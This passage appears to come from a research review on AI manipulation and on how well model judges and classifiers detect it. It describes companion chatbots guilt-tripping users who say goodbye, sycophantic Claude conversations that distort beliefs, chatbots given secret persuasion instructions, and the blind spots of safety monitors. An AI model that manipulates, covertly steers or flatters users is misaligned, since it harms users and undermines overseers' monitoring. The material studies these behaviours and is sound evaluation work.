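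Three annotators labelled 60 of the agent's answers. On average, pairs of annotators agreed 98% of the time on whether the agent had refused and 81% of the time on whether it had given harmful help. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 for refusal but only 0.49 for harmful help. The annotators could evidently follow instructions, so the concept of harmful help is probably hard to apply. For example, advice on "regaining control" of a conversation might help a bully, or it might help someone a bully keeps interrupting.

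Tan and colleagues do not report how well their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people, only how well people agreed with each other. The judge found harmful help in 69% of the agent's answers to manipulators and 2% of its answers to victims. A general instruction to be safe reduced the rate for manipulators only to 60%. They then added a filter that blocked an answer if the judge gave it a high risk score or detected certain tactics. The judge found no harmful help after filtering, but this was almost guaranteed because the filter used the same judge. A second judge model also found none, which is better evidence, but people did not check the filtered answers.

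A filter can raise a false alarm when it lacks information about who is speaking. In one case, a user said that a chat partner had told them nobody else understood them, and asked whether this was manipulative. The agent explained the tactic, but a version of the filter that was not given the user's role blocked the explanation as manipulation.

Tan and colleagues also tested 40 short multi-turn conversations. The judge found harmful help in six of the 20 that involved manipulators, or 30%. This is lower than the 69% for single prompts, but the scenarios were different, so the difference does not show that a longer history makes an agent safer.

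### Goodbyes to companion apps

Studies of real products can show whether manipulation happens outside benchmarks. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

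In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The chatbots made users feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, or ignored the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. These rates apply only when users say goodbye, which they did in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of real-user data. Farewells were more common in long conversations.

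De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages people sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
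| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It kept people chatting for about 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye, and did not make readers more inclined to leave the app. Readers rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they could recognise the tactic when asked.

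De Freitas and colleagues did not test any classifiers on these replies. A classifier that relied on hostile wording would probably catch the reply about grabbing the user's arm but miss the polite hint, which had more than twice the effect on the number of messages. The user's previous message would show that the chatbot was responding to a goodbye, so a classifier would not need weeks of context to do better.

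Manipulation doesn't always build up slowly. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It seems to have worked by making people curious. Guilt did not explain the effect of any of the replies, perhaps because people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they have just met. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond differently to a plea not to leave. The measured harm was little more than a minute of extra chatting.

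### Disempowering conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest study of whole conversations. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

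A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then read each remaining conversation and rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated the user's attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. It was more common when users showed attachment to the chatbot or depended on it.

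The study gives the best evidence here for judging a conversation as a whole. In most groups of conversations that could distort beliefs, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. A user might mention a suspicion about a colleague, get agreement from the chatbot, and return with a larger theory. By the fortieth exchange, the chatbot might be confirming a conspiracy. A classifier that scored each reply alone could have passed many of them as supportive. The other two kinds of harm usually stayed steady, as users kept asking for verdicts on a partner or for messages to send.

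Little of this was manipulation in the usual sense. Users generally asked the chatbot to agree with them, and it did. They also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so an operator who relied on complaints would miss most of the problem.

The ratings are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 13 conversations for every one with severe potential to distort beliefs.

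For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only single transcripts. Someone who starts a new chat every evening could become dependent over several months without any one conversation looking unusual. A classifier that judges whole conversations instead of single messages can therefore still miss harm that builds up across chats.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If small influences add up, a chatbot that people use every day might change their minds without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government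 to everyone. It could raise the subject only briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by about 21. The margin of error for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on this measure may have been zero.

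One reason was that people rarely saw the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. But more exposure did not seem to strengthen the effect. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more. Weekly surveys did not show the effect growing over time either. In a later analysis, the effect was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey. Perhaps each mention had a small effect that soon faded, although the researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal.

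These results count against the idea that weak political messages become powerful through repetition. They also fit Tadepalli's broader argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the strong effects of AI persuasion in studies have not appeared in the real world.

The experiment provides much less evidence about attachment. Velez and colleagues measured policy views and opinions of the chatbot, not whether people came to love it, depend on it or see less of their friends. Their chatbot also had to wait for a suitable topic, and it argued against what people already believed. A groomer can build affection in almost any message and usually agrees with the other person.

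Persuasion and attachment probably work differently too. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage in open debate to how much information it supplies. The covert chatbot had little room for information, with a median of 54 words about basic income per persuasive conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. Attachment may depend more on attention and regular contact, which a chatbot used daily can easily provide, as the small week-long trial in the romance-baiting study suggested.

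The experiment also did not test emotional manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. The covert chatbot hid its purpose but still used arguments. Trials that track users' loneliness and dependence, such as a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, are more relevant to emotional harm that builds up slowly.

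Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by repeatedly sending a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers become more political. This could reveal a pattern too faint to find in any one conversation. In their experiment, however, the chatbot argued in different directions depending on the user's views, so auditors would have to pose as users with different opinions. They would also have to simulate months of intimacy to find a companion chatbot that becomes possessive only after that long.

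## Whether model judges discount feeling

A model judge can read a whole conversation under a policy that covers manipulation and still pass it as harmless. One suggested reason is that language models read analytically: they assess a text's claims and the quality of its arguments but give too little weight to how it would make someone feel.

This idea combines three claims:

- The judge is unmoved, meaning that emotional content does not change its own verdicts.
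- The judge predicts that other people will be unmoved too.
- The judge therefore gives emotional content lower harm scores.

A model judge could be unmoved by an emotional message and still predict its effect on a reader. A fraud investigator can read swindlers' love letters without feeling anything and still know that they would work on a lonely person. An easily moved judge might even do worse, because it might treat a scammer's letter as sincere and classify it as safe.

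A model judge's predictions about how people will respond to an emotional appeal don't determine its harm score, because the score also depends on the judge's policy. If a policy bans using affection to press someone for money, a judge can apply the rule to a clumsy letter that would fool nobody. A judge that predicts every emotional appeal will succeed may still let them all through if its policy covers only weapons and threats.

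### Sympathy in a war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In the case, a military commander was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

The experiment varied two things independently, producing four versions of the case (a 2×2 design). The defendant was either sympathetic (he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation) or unsympathetic (he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse). The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. Judges have good legal reasons to follow precedent, but a defendant's likeability should not affect their decision.

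Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 students. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when precedent supported doing so. These rates are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

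Sympathy apparently swayed the federal judges, although only about eight of them saw each version. Across all four versions, they were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one. GPT-4o, like the students, followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. It was 6 points less likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction, a difference that could easily be chance.

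Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. In its reasons, GPT-4o often wrote that the defendant's good deeds after the war were irrelevant.

GPT-4o may have been following the rules of its role, since the law tells judges to ignore sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that it learned the official account of judging from its training text. None of the federal judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on those reasons would not learn how much sympathy had affected their decisions. A safety judge's written reasons may likewise omit what influenced its score.

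Posner and Saran also ran 14 checks, using GPT-4o and six other models at various settings. In 12 of them, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But some newer models responded to sympathy. Of the eight checks in which the model could read every document in full, three showed leniency towards the sympathetic defendant, one showed the reverse, and four showed no effect. Llama 4 Scout was lenient at both settings, and GPT-4.1 at only one.

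Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. This seems unlikely, because by their own account the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Emotional statements to a simulated jury

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested newer models as jurors, a role in which emotion traditionally matters more. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases, two possible defendants for each, and 12 juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Twenty models played the jurors and made more than 400,000 decisions. Each juror gave a verdict with and without a statement in which the defendant appealed to the jury's feelings, justified the act or expressed remorse. The study used an expert's scale to convert the verdicts into severity scores from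 0 (not guilty) to 15.

Depending on the model, the statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged. On average, it made five models more lenient and 15 harsher. The largest average changes were only about half a point, with Gemini 3 Flash 0.55 points more lenient and Qwen3 0.59 points harsher. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, or strong emotion as a reason for distrust.

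Twelve Americans without legal training reacted similarly when they judged 25 of the cases. The statements made their verdicts 0.29 points harsher on average. On the same cases, 12 of the 20 models became harsher than the people did. The people tended to give milder verdicts when the statements were more emotional and harsher verdicts when the statements were more remorseful.

The statements also contained new claims, such as that the victim had attacked first, so a changed verdict may not be a response to emotion. Wu partly addressed this by having a lawyer rate how emotional and remorseful each statement was. A modest majority of the models tended to give more lenient verdicts when the statements were more emotional, but others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, tended to give harsher ones. The statements may also have differed in other ways, and a model can change its verdict by chance when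 asked the same question twice.

These results suggest that calling current models "unmoved" is too simple. The direction of their response to emotion also matters for safety, because a judge that treats strong emotion as a sign of dishonesty would give an emotional scam a higher harm score, whereas the analytical account predicts a lower one.

### Persuasion by skilled advocates

If models read analytically, the merits of an argument should affect their judgments more than its presentation does. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an advocate's skill affects a model's legal decisions. The study used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model judges, some of them the same model at different settings, chose the winners.

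The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half its contests if skill made no difference. For any pair of advocates, they defined persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

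All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to 91% of contests, depending on the judge. Content had some influence. Giving an advocate the arguments from the real case raised its win rate in all eight tests, though usually only slightly.

Legally irrelevant features also affected the decisions. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. One set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials after reading an argument for the other side, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

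Human experts did not provide a clear standard for comparison. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate did.

Suttle and Lillis did not vary emotion, so their experiment can't show whether an emotional appeal would have worked. It does show that a model's decision can depend on more than the merits of a case. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists other known influences on model judges, including wordy or stylish writing and a preference for their own output. In one example, two judges confirmed that a program had copied all 200 rows of a database correctly. The judge that had also read a false warning attributed to an expert scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and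 failed it.

### Predicting what other people will choose

A model's predictions about other people need a separate test. One approach uses gambles, for which there is a standard theory of rational choice. A gamble's expected value is the average amount it would pay if someone could play it many times:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Each x is a possible payment and each p is its probability. Suppose someone can either take $5 or toss a coin and win $12 on heads. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $0 = $6. A person who always maximised expected value would choose the toss, but many people prefer the certain $5.

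Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. The table gives the results when the models wrote out their reasoning first. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Predictions by | Correlation with the choice of highest expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
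| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |

People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with the choice of highest expected value, so all five models overestimated how rational people were. The two GPT-4 models predicted almost perfect rationality. When GPT-4o answered without writing out its reasoning, its correlation with expected value fell to 0.28, but its correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

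These results only indirectly support the idea that models underestimate emotion. Someone who takes the certain $5 may be cautious without being emotional, and a small gamble doesn't arouse the affection or fear that a scam does. A model might overestimate how carefully people calculate and still correctly predict that frightened people will pay a scammer. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

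In a more relevant check, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how 25 federal judges would vote in each version of the war crimes case. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in each of three versions and 17 in the fourth, missing the large effect of sympathy on the real judges. But it also predicted almost no effect of precedent, so its answers may only reflect an assumption that most appeals fail.

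Newer work on human biases is more encouraging. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models predicted individuals' investment choices with 62% accuracy, which rose to 76% when they could also read an earlier conversation with the person. A judge might similarly make better predictions if it could read someone's replies to a scammer as well as the scammer's messages.

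Telling a model that people are biased can make its predictions worse. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) compared simulated decisions with those of real people. With neutral instructions, every bias the models showed also appeared in the human data. When the models were told to behave in a biased way, only 67% of their biases did, because they now showed a bias in investment decisions where people had shown none. For the same reason, telling a safety judge that emotion easily sways people might cause too many false alarms.

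*Cross-Centaur* (2026) summarises recent studies in which models both reflect human biases and differ from them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) attributes some of the difference to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. If that is right, it matters for safety because model judges are normally post-trained.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

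*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) is the closest test of how models treat emotional persuasion. It uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their mind. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply separately.

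The models got between 41% and 46% of their judgements wrong, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5.

Chen, Chen and Li also had another model label each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. People and models differed most on replies that relied on emotion alone, which the models underrated. This is the best direct evidence that models discount feeling when they judge persuasion. But only about 60 replies, or 1% of the collection, were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

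The models overestimated how persuasive replies were when they combined emotion with the other two kinds of appeal. These replies changed the poster's mind 57% of the time, while the models judged on average that they would do so 66% of the time. A skilled scammer's message usually combines affection with apparent facts and a show of expertise, so it may resemble these replies more than the purely emotional ones.

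Models were also less likely to judge a reply persuasive when it used more words about belonging, such as "we" and "our", though these words made no reliable difference to people. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that inclusive language may make an argument seem less forceful to a model. A judge with this tendency could underrate how persuasive an appeal to group loyalty is.

In one condition of the experiment, the models played the original poster and reported whether the reply had changed their view. In the other, they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers. All eight models rated the replies less persuasive as observers. A safety judge normally reads as an observer too, so it may underestimate how persuasive a text is, even if the same model would rate it higher when playing the victim.

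People who post on ChangeMyView are an unusual audience because they have asked strangers to argue with them. They may reward evidence more than most people do, and they have no emotional bond with the people who reply.

### Right on average, wrong on individual texts

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested the effect of emotion more directly by changing how emotional an argument was while keeping its meaning. They used 250 pairs of English and German arguments, each pair taking the same side on the same topic. GPT-4o made the emotional argument calmer, the calm one more emotional, or both. Five people then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. If the ranking stayed the same after the rewrite, emotion had made no difference.

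Emotion left people's rankings unchanged in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. In political debates, it made arguments more convincing about 8 percentage points more often than it made them less convincing. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health and finance, it made arguments less convincing in 30% of cases and more convincing in 14%.

Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 models. The models' rankings stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of cases, and when emotion had an effect, it usually helped. This overall pattern resembled that of people, but the models agreed poorly with the majority of people on individual cases. Their macro F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, while guessing among three answers would score about 0.33.

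A model can therefore respond to emotion about as often as people do, but on the wrong texts. Suppose emotion makes 20 of 100 messages more persuasive. A judge that picks 20 of the other 80 would have the right average but miss all the messages that emotion affected. An evaluation that reported only averages would not reveal this error.

Disagreement among the people limited how high the scores could go, since all five agreed on at most 16% of the pairs. The models were also small or old by current standards, and the larger ones generally matched people better.

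The instructions affected how some models treated emotion. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest model judged emotion to weaken arguments more often than to strengthen them. A grader whose instructions focus on faulty reasoning might also treat emotion as a flaw and overlook its effect on the reader.

### From a predicted effect to a harm score

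None of the experiments described so far in this section had a model rate how harmful a text was, which is the judgment that matters most for safety. Even if models underrate how persuasive purely emotional appeals are, this would lower harm scores only if the judge based them on persuasiveness. Many safety policies require judging a text by its content instead.

The model judges that Luo tested for manipulation seem to err by flagging safe answers rather than by missing manipulative ones. However, Luo's test did not compare emotional answers with argumentative ones of equal effect, so the judges could still have a smaller bias towards passing emotional answers.

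A direct test could use an emotional and an argumentative version of the same fraudulent investment offer that had persuaded equal shares of readers in an experiment. Researchers would ask the same judge whether it found each version convincing, how many readers would invest, and what harm score it would give. If the judge predicted too few investors for the emotional version and gave it a lower harm score, the result would support the analytical account. If its predictions were accurate but it still gave the emotional version a lower harm score, the cause would more likely be the policy or its wording.

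The test would also have to account for judges that are strict in general. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 23 models with human ratings of 631 debate speeches, each scored from 1 to 5 by 15 people. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. A low persuasiveness score for an emotional speech therefore doesn't prove that the judge discounted its emotion.

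Comparing emotional and argumentative texts would remove this problem if a judge were equally strict with all texts, but the models that Sternlicht and colleagues tested were not. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. If the emotional texts in a test were clumsier than the argumentative ones, such a judge could appear biased against emotion.

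### Agreement mistaken for quality

A model judge may also score two texts differently because one matches its trained beliefs. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, built a collection of 27,756 persuasive arguments on different sides of subjective, harmful and misinformation topics. They asked models to judge the rhetoric and ignore whether the claim was right. The models still scored bare assertions that matched their trained beliefs above well-made arguments against them. Higher ratings for claims that matched those beliefs accounted for 88% of the failures the researchers analysed. They found similar problems when models marked essays and judged debates.

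If a model judge has been trained to favor or reject certain content, its harm scores could suggest a bias against emotion that doesn't exist, or hide a real one. Suppose a scammer sends one message saying "People who love each other share everything" and another arguing that the financial regulator's warning about a fund is mistaken. The first message might get a lower harm score because the judge discounts feeling, or because the message expresses a value the model was trained to favor while the second disputes an official source. With fear speech, the emotional message might get the higher score because the model has learned to reject such messages.

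Separating these explanations would require a 2×2 design like the one in the war crimes experiment, with messages that fit or contradict the model's trained beliefs, each in an emotional and an argumentative version. If only agreement affected the harm score, changing the style would make no difference. Agreement may plausibly distort harm scores in the same way as ratings of persuasive quality, since a model's trained beliefs include beliefs about what is harmful, but this is still a conjecture because Zahraei and colleagues measured the persuasiveness ratings.

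### What tests of emotional understanding measure

One reply to the analytical account is that language models understand emotions well. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The questions describe situations and ask, for example, what someone would feel or which response would help most. On average, the models answered 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies.

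This is good evidence that models can recognise what a text would make someone feel. It also fits the propaganda tests described earlier, in which general models identified loaded language better than most kinds of faulty reasoning.

But recognising an emotion is easier than estimating its effect. A judge may correctly predict that a message would make its reader feel guilty, but not whether the guilt would lead the reader to send money. In Chen and Eger's experiment, even the models that matched people's general response to emotion did badly at identifying which arguments emotion would affect. Standard tests also use short questions with fixed answers, and the correct answer often reflects expert consensus. Such questions don't describe the history that shapes a victim's reaction after two months of daily messages.

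An operator could write a policy that tells the judge to identify the feeling a message tries to arouse, and then what the sender wants the reader to do while feeling it. This might help if the judge recognizes the emotion but ignores it when scoring. It wouldn't help if the judge misjudges the emotion's effect. A model can also discuss a factor and still disregard it, as GPT-4o did when it refused to give weight to sympathy.

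### How a judge's bias passes to a classifier

Many harm classifiers learn from labels that a model judge has written, so an error in the judge could spread to systems that never use it directly. During training, the classifier learns to estimate

s(x) = P(the judge labels text x as harmful)

This isn't the same as the probability that x is harmful. If the judge regularly calls a certain kind of harmful message safe, the classifier gets a better training score by doing the same.

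A classifier trained on a judge's labels can remove the judge's bias or enlarge it, depending on the kind of error and the threshold. Suppose a judge labels 90% of harmful argumentative messages as harmful but only 60% of harmful emotional ones, and nothing in the text distinguishes the messages it misses from those it catches. A well-trained classifier that can recognise both groups would score the argumentative messages at about 0.9 and the emotional ones at about 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every message in both groups, and the bias would disappear. At a threshold of 0.7, it would miss every emotional message, and the gap would grow from 30 percentage points to 100. Operators who raise the threshold to avoid false alarms could therefore make the bias much worse.

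A consistent error is harder to remove. If the judge passes every affectionate message that doesn't mention money, the classifier can learn that rule and score such messages near zero. Lowering the threshold would then catch few of the harmful ones without also flagging many harmless messages.

There is good evidence that classifiers inherit bias from human labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied datasets of tweets in which annotators had disproportionately marked African American English as offensive. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Annotators marked fewer such tweets as offensive when they were told about the dialect, so better instructions to labellers can reduce the bias.

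Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model prompted to love owls could pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers. After training on the lists, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally required both models to share a base model. The study concerned preferences and generated text rather than harm labels, but it suggests that removing suspicious examples from the training data may not remove everything a model passes on.

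A model trained on another model's labels doesn't always copy that model's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models usually did better than the weak ones. They could draw on knowledge from their earlier training. A small classifier has less of this knowledge, so it may be more likely to reproduce the judge's errors, though this would need testing for emotional content.

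Using several judges would remove errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Chen, Chen and Li found that their eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A majority vote among such models could therefore still underrate purely emotional appeals.

Replacing the judges with human labellers might not solve the problem either, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the preferences that people and GPT-4o inferred from someone's choices. A labeller who has to guess how a message would affect a stranger may make the same mistake as the model.

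## Whether graders' scores predict effects on people

A labeller can look for manipulative cues in a message, such as an attempt to make the reader feel guilty, without guessing how a stranger would react. The invented message about the secret fund, "If you trusted me, you would move your savings tonight", contains an appeal to guilt and a deadline, whoever reads it. Scoring its likely effect is harder, because the same message might persuade a lonely person after two months of daily contact but not a fraud investigator.

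Researchers who test models similarly distinguish propensity, which is how often a model produces manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how much its output changes what people believe or do. Propensity is easier to measure because only the grader has to read the output. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* gives another reason to score attempts at persuasion instead of successes. An attempt that seems to fail may still create doubt, or work on vulnerable people who were not in the experiment.

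If messages with more cues also changed people more, a cue count could replace an expensive experiment.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both cues and effects. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

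The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group chatted with a model that had secret instructions to steer them towards one option with specific manipulative cues. The second group chatted with a model that had the same secret goal but was not told to use those cues, and was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third, a control group, read static cards that favoured one side.

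In the policy experiments, people gave their view of a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that could leave them groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Participants recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100, had at least five exchanges with the model or read the cards, and then recorded their view again.

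Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Participants could then take two actions, one of which cost them part of a small bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

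The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
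| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study itself reports odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who did not, and

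odds ratio = odds with AI / odds with cards

The share of people who changed sides on a policy rose from 31% to 49% when the AI was told to manipulate. The odds ratio was 2.1, though the share rose by a factor of about 1.6.

AI had its largest advantage over the cards in finance. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. The health cards looked like reviews from other users ("I was out cold in 15 minutes!") and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the model repetitive on this subject. The cards also argued for one side, so the table compares AI with other one-sided material, not with no exposure.

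People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, these comparisons combined the AI groups with the card readers, so they don't show that AI had a bigger advantage over the cards in one country than in another.

### More cues, similar effects

A model judge looked for eight cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
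- maligning another group
- raising doubts about people or institutions around the user, such as the news media
- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues.

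The first model therefore produced replies with cues more than three times as often, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. In finance and health, three of the eight outcomes differed significantly, each with more change in the group whose model was instructed to manipulate. But the judge did not count cues in those conversations, so we don't know how much more manipulative the replies were.

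The extra cues may still have had a small effect. The group whose model was told to manipulate was ahead on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be, because the same people contributed to several outcomes. For flipped policy views, the gap was about 3 points with a margin of error of about 6, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 9.

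The two groups' experiences also overlapped more than the cue rates suggest. If cues appeared independently in each reply, someone in the goal-only group who read five replies would have had a 37% chance of seeing at least one cue (1 − 0.912^5), compared with 84% in the other group (1 − 0.697^5). Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. Many people in the goal-only group probably still saw at least one cue, so the comparison is between seeing fewer cues and seeing more.

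### How accurately the judge counted

Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge against 5,401 annotations of 499 replies. The annotators were experts, paid online workers and the researchers. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples. It missed about 6% of the cues, and about 7% of its flags were wrong.

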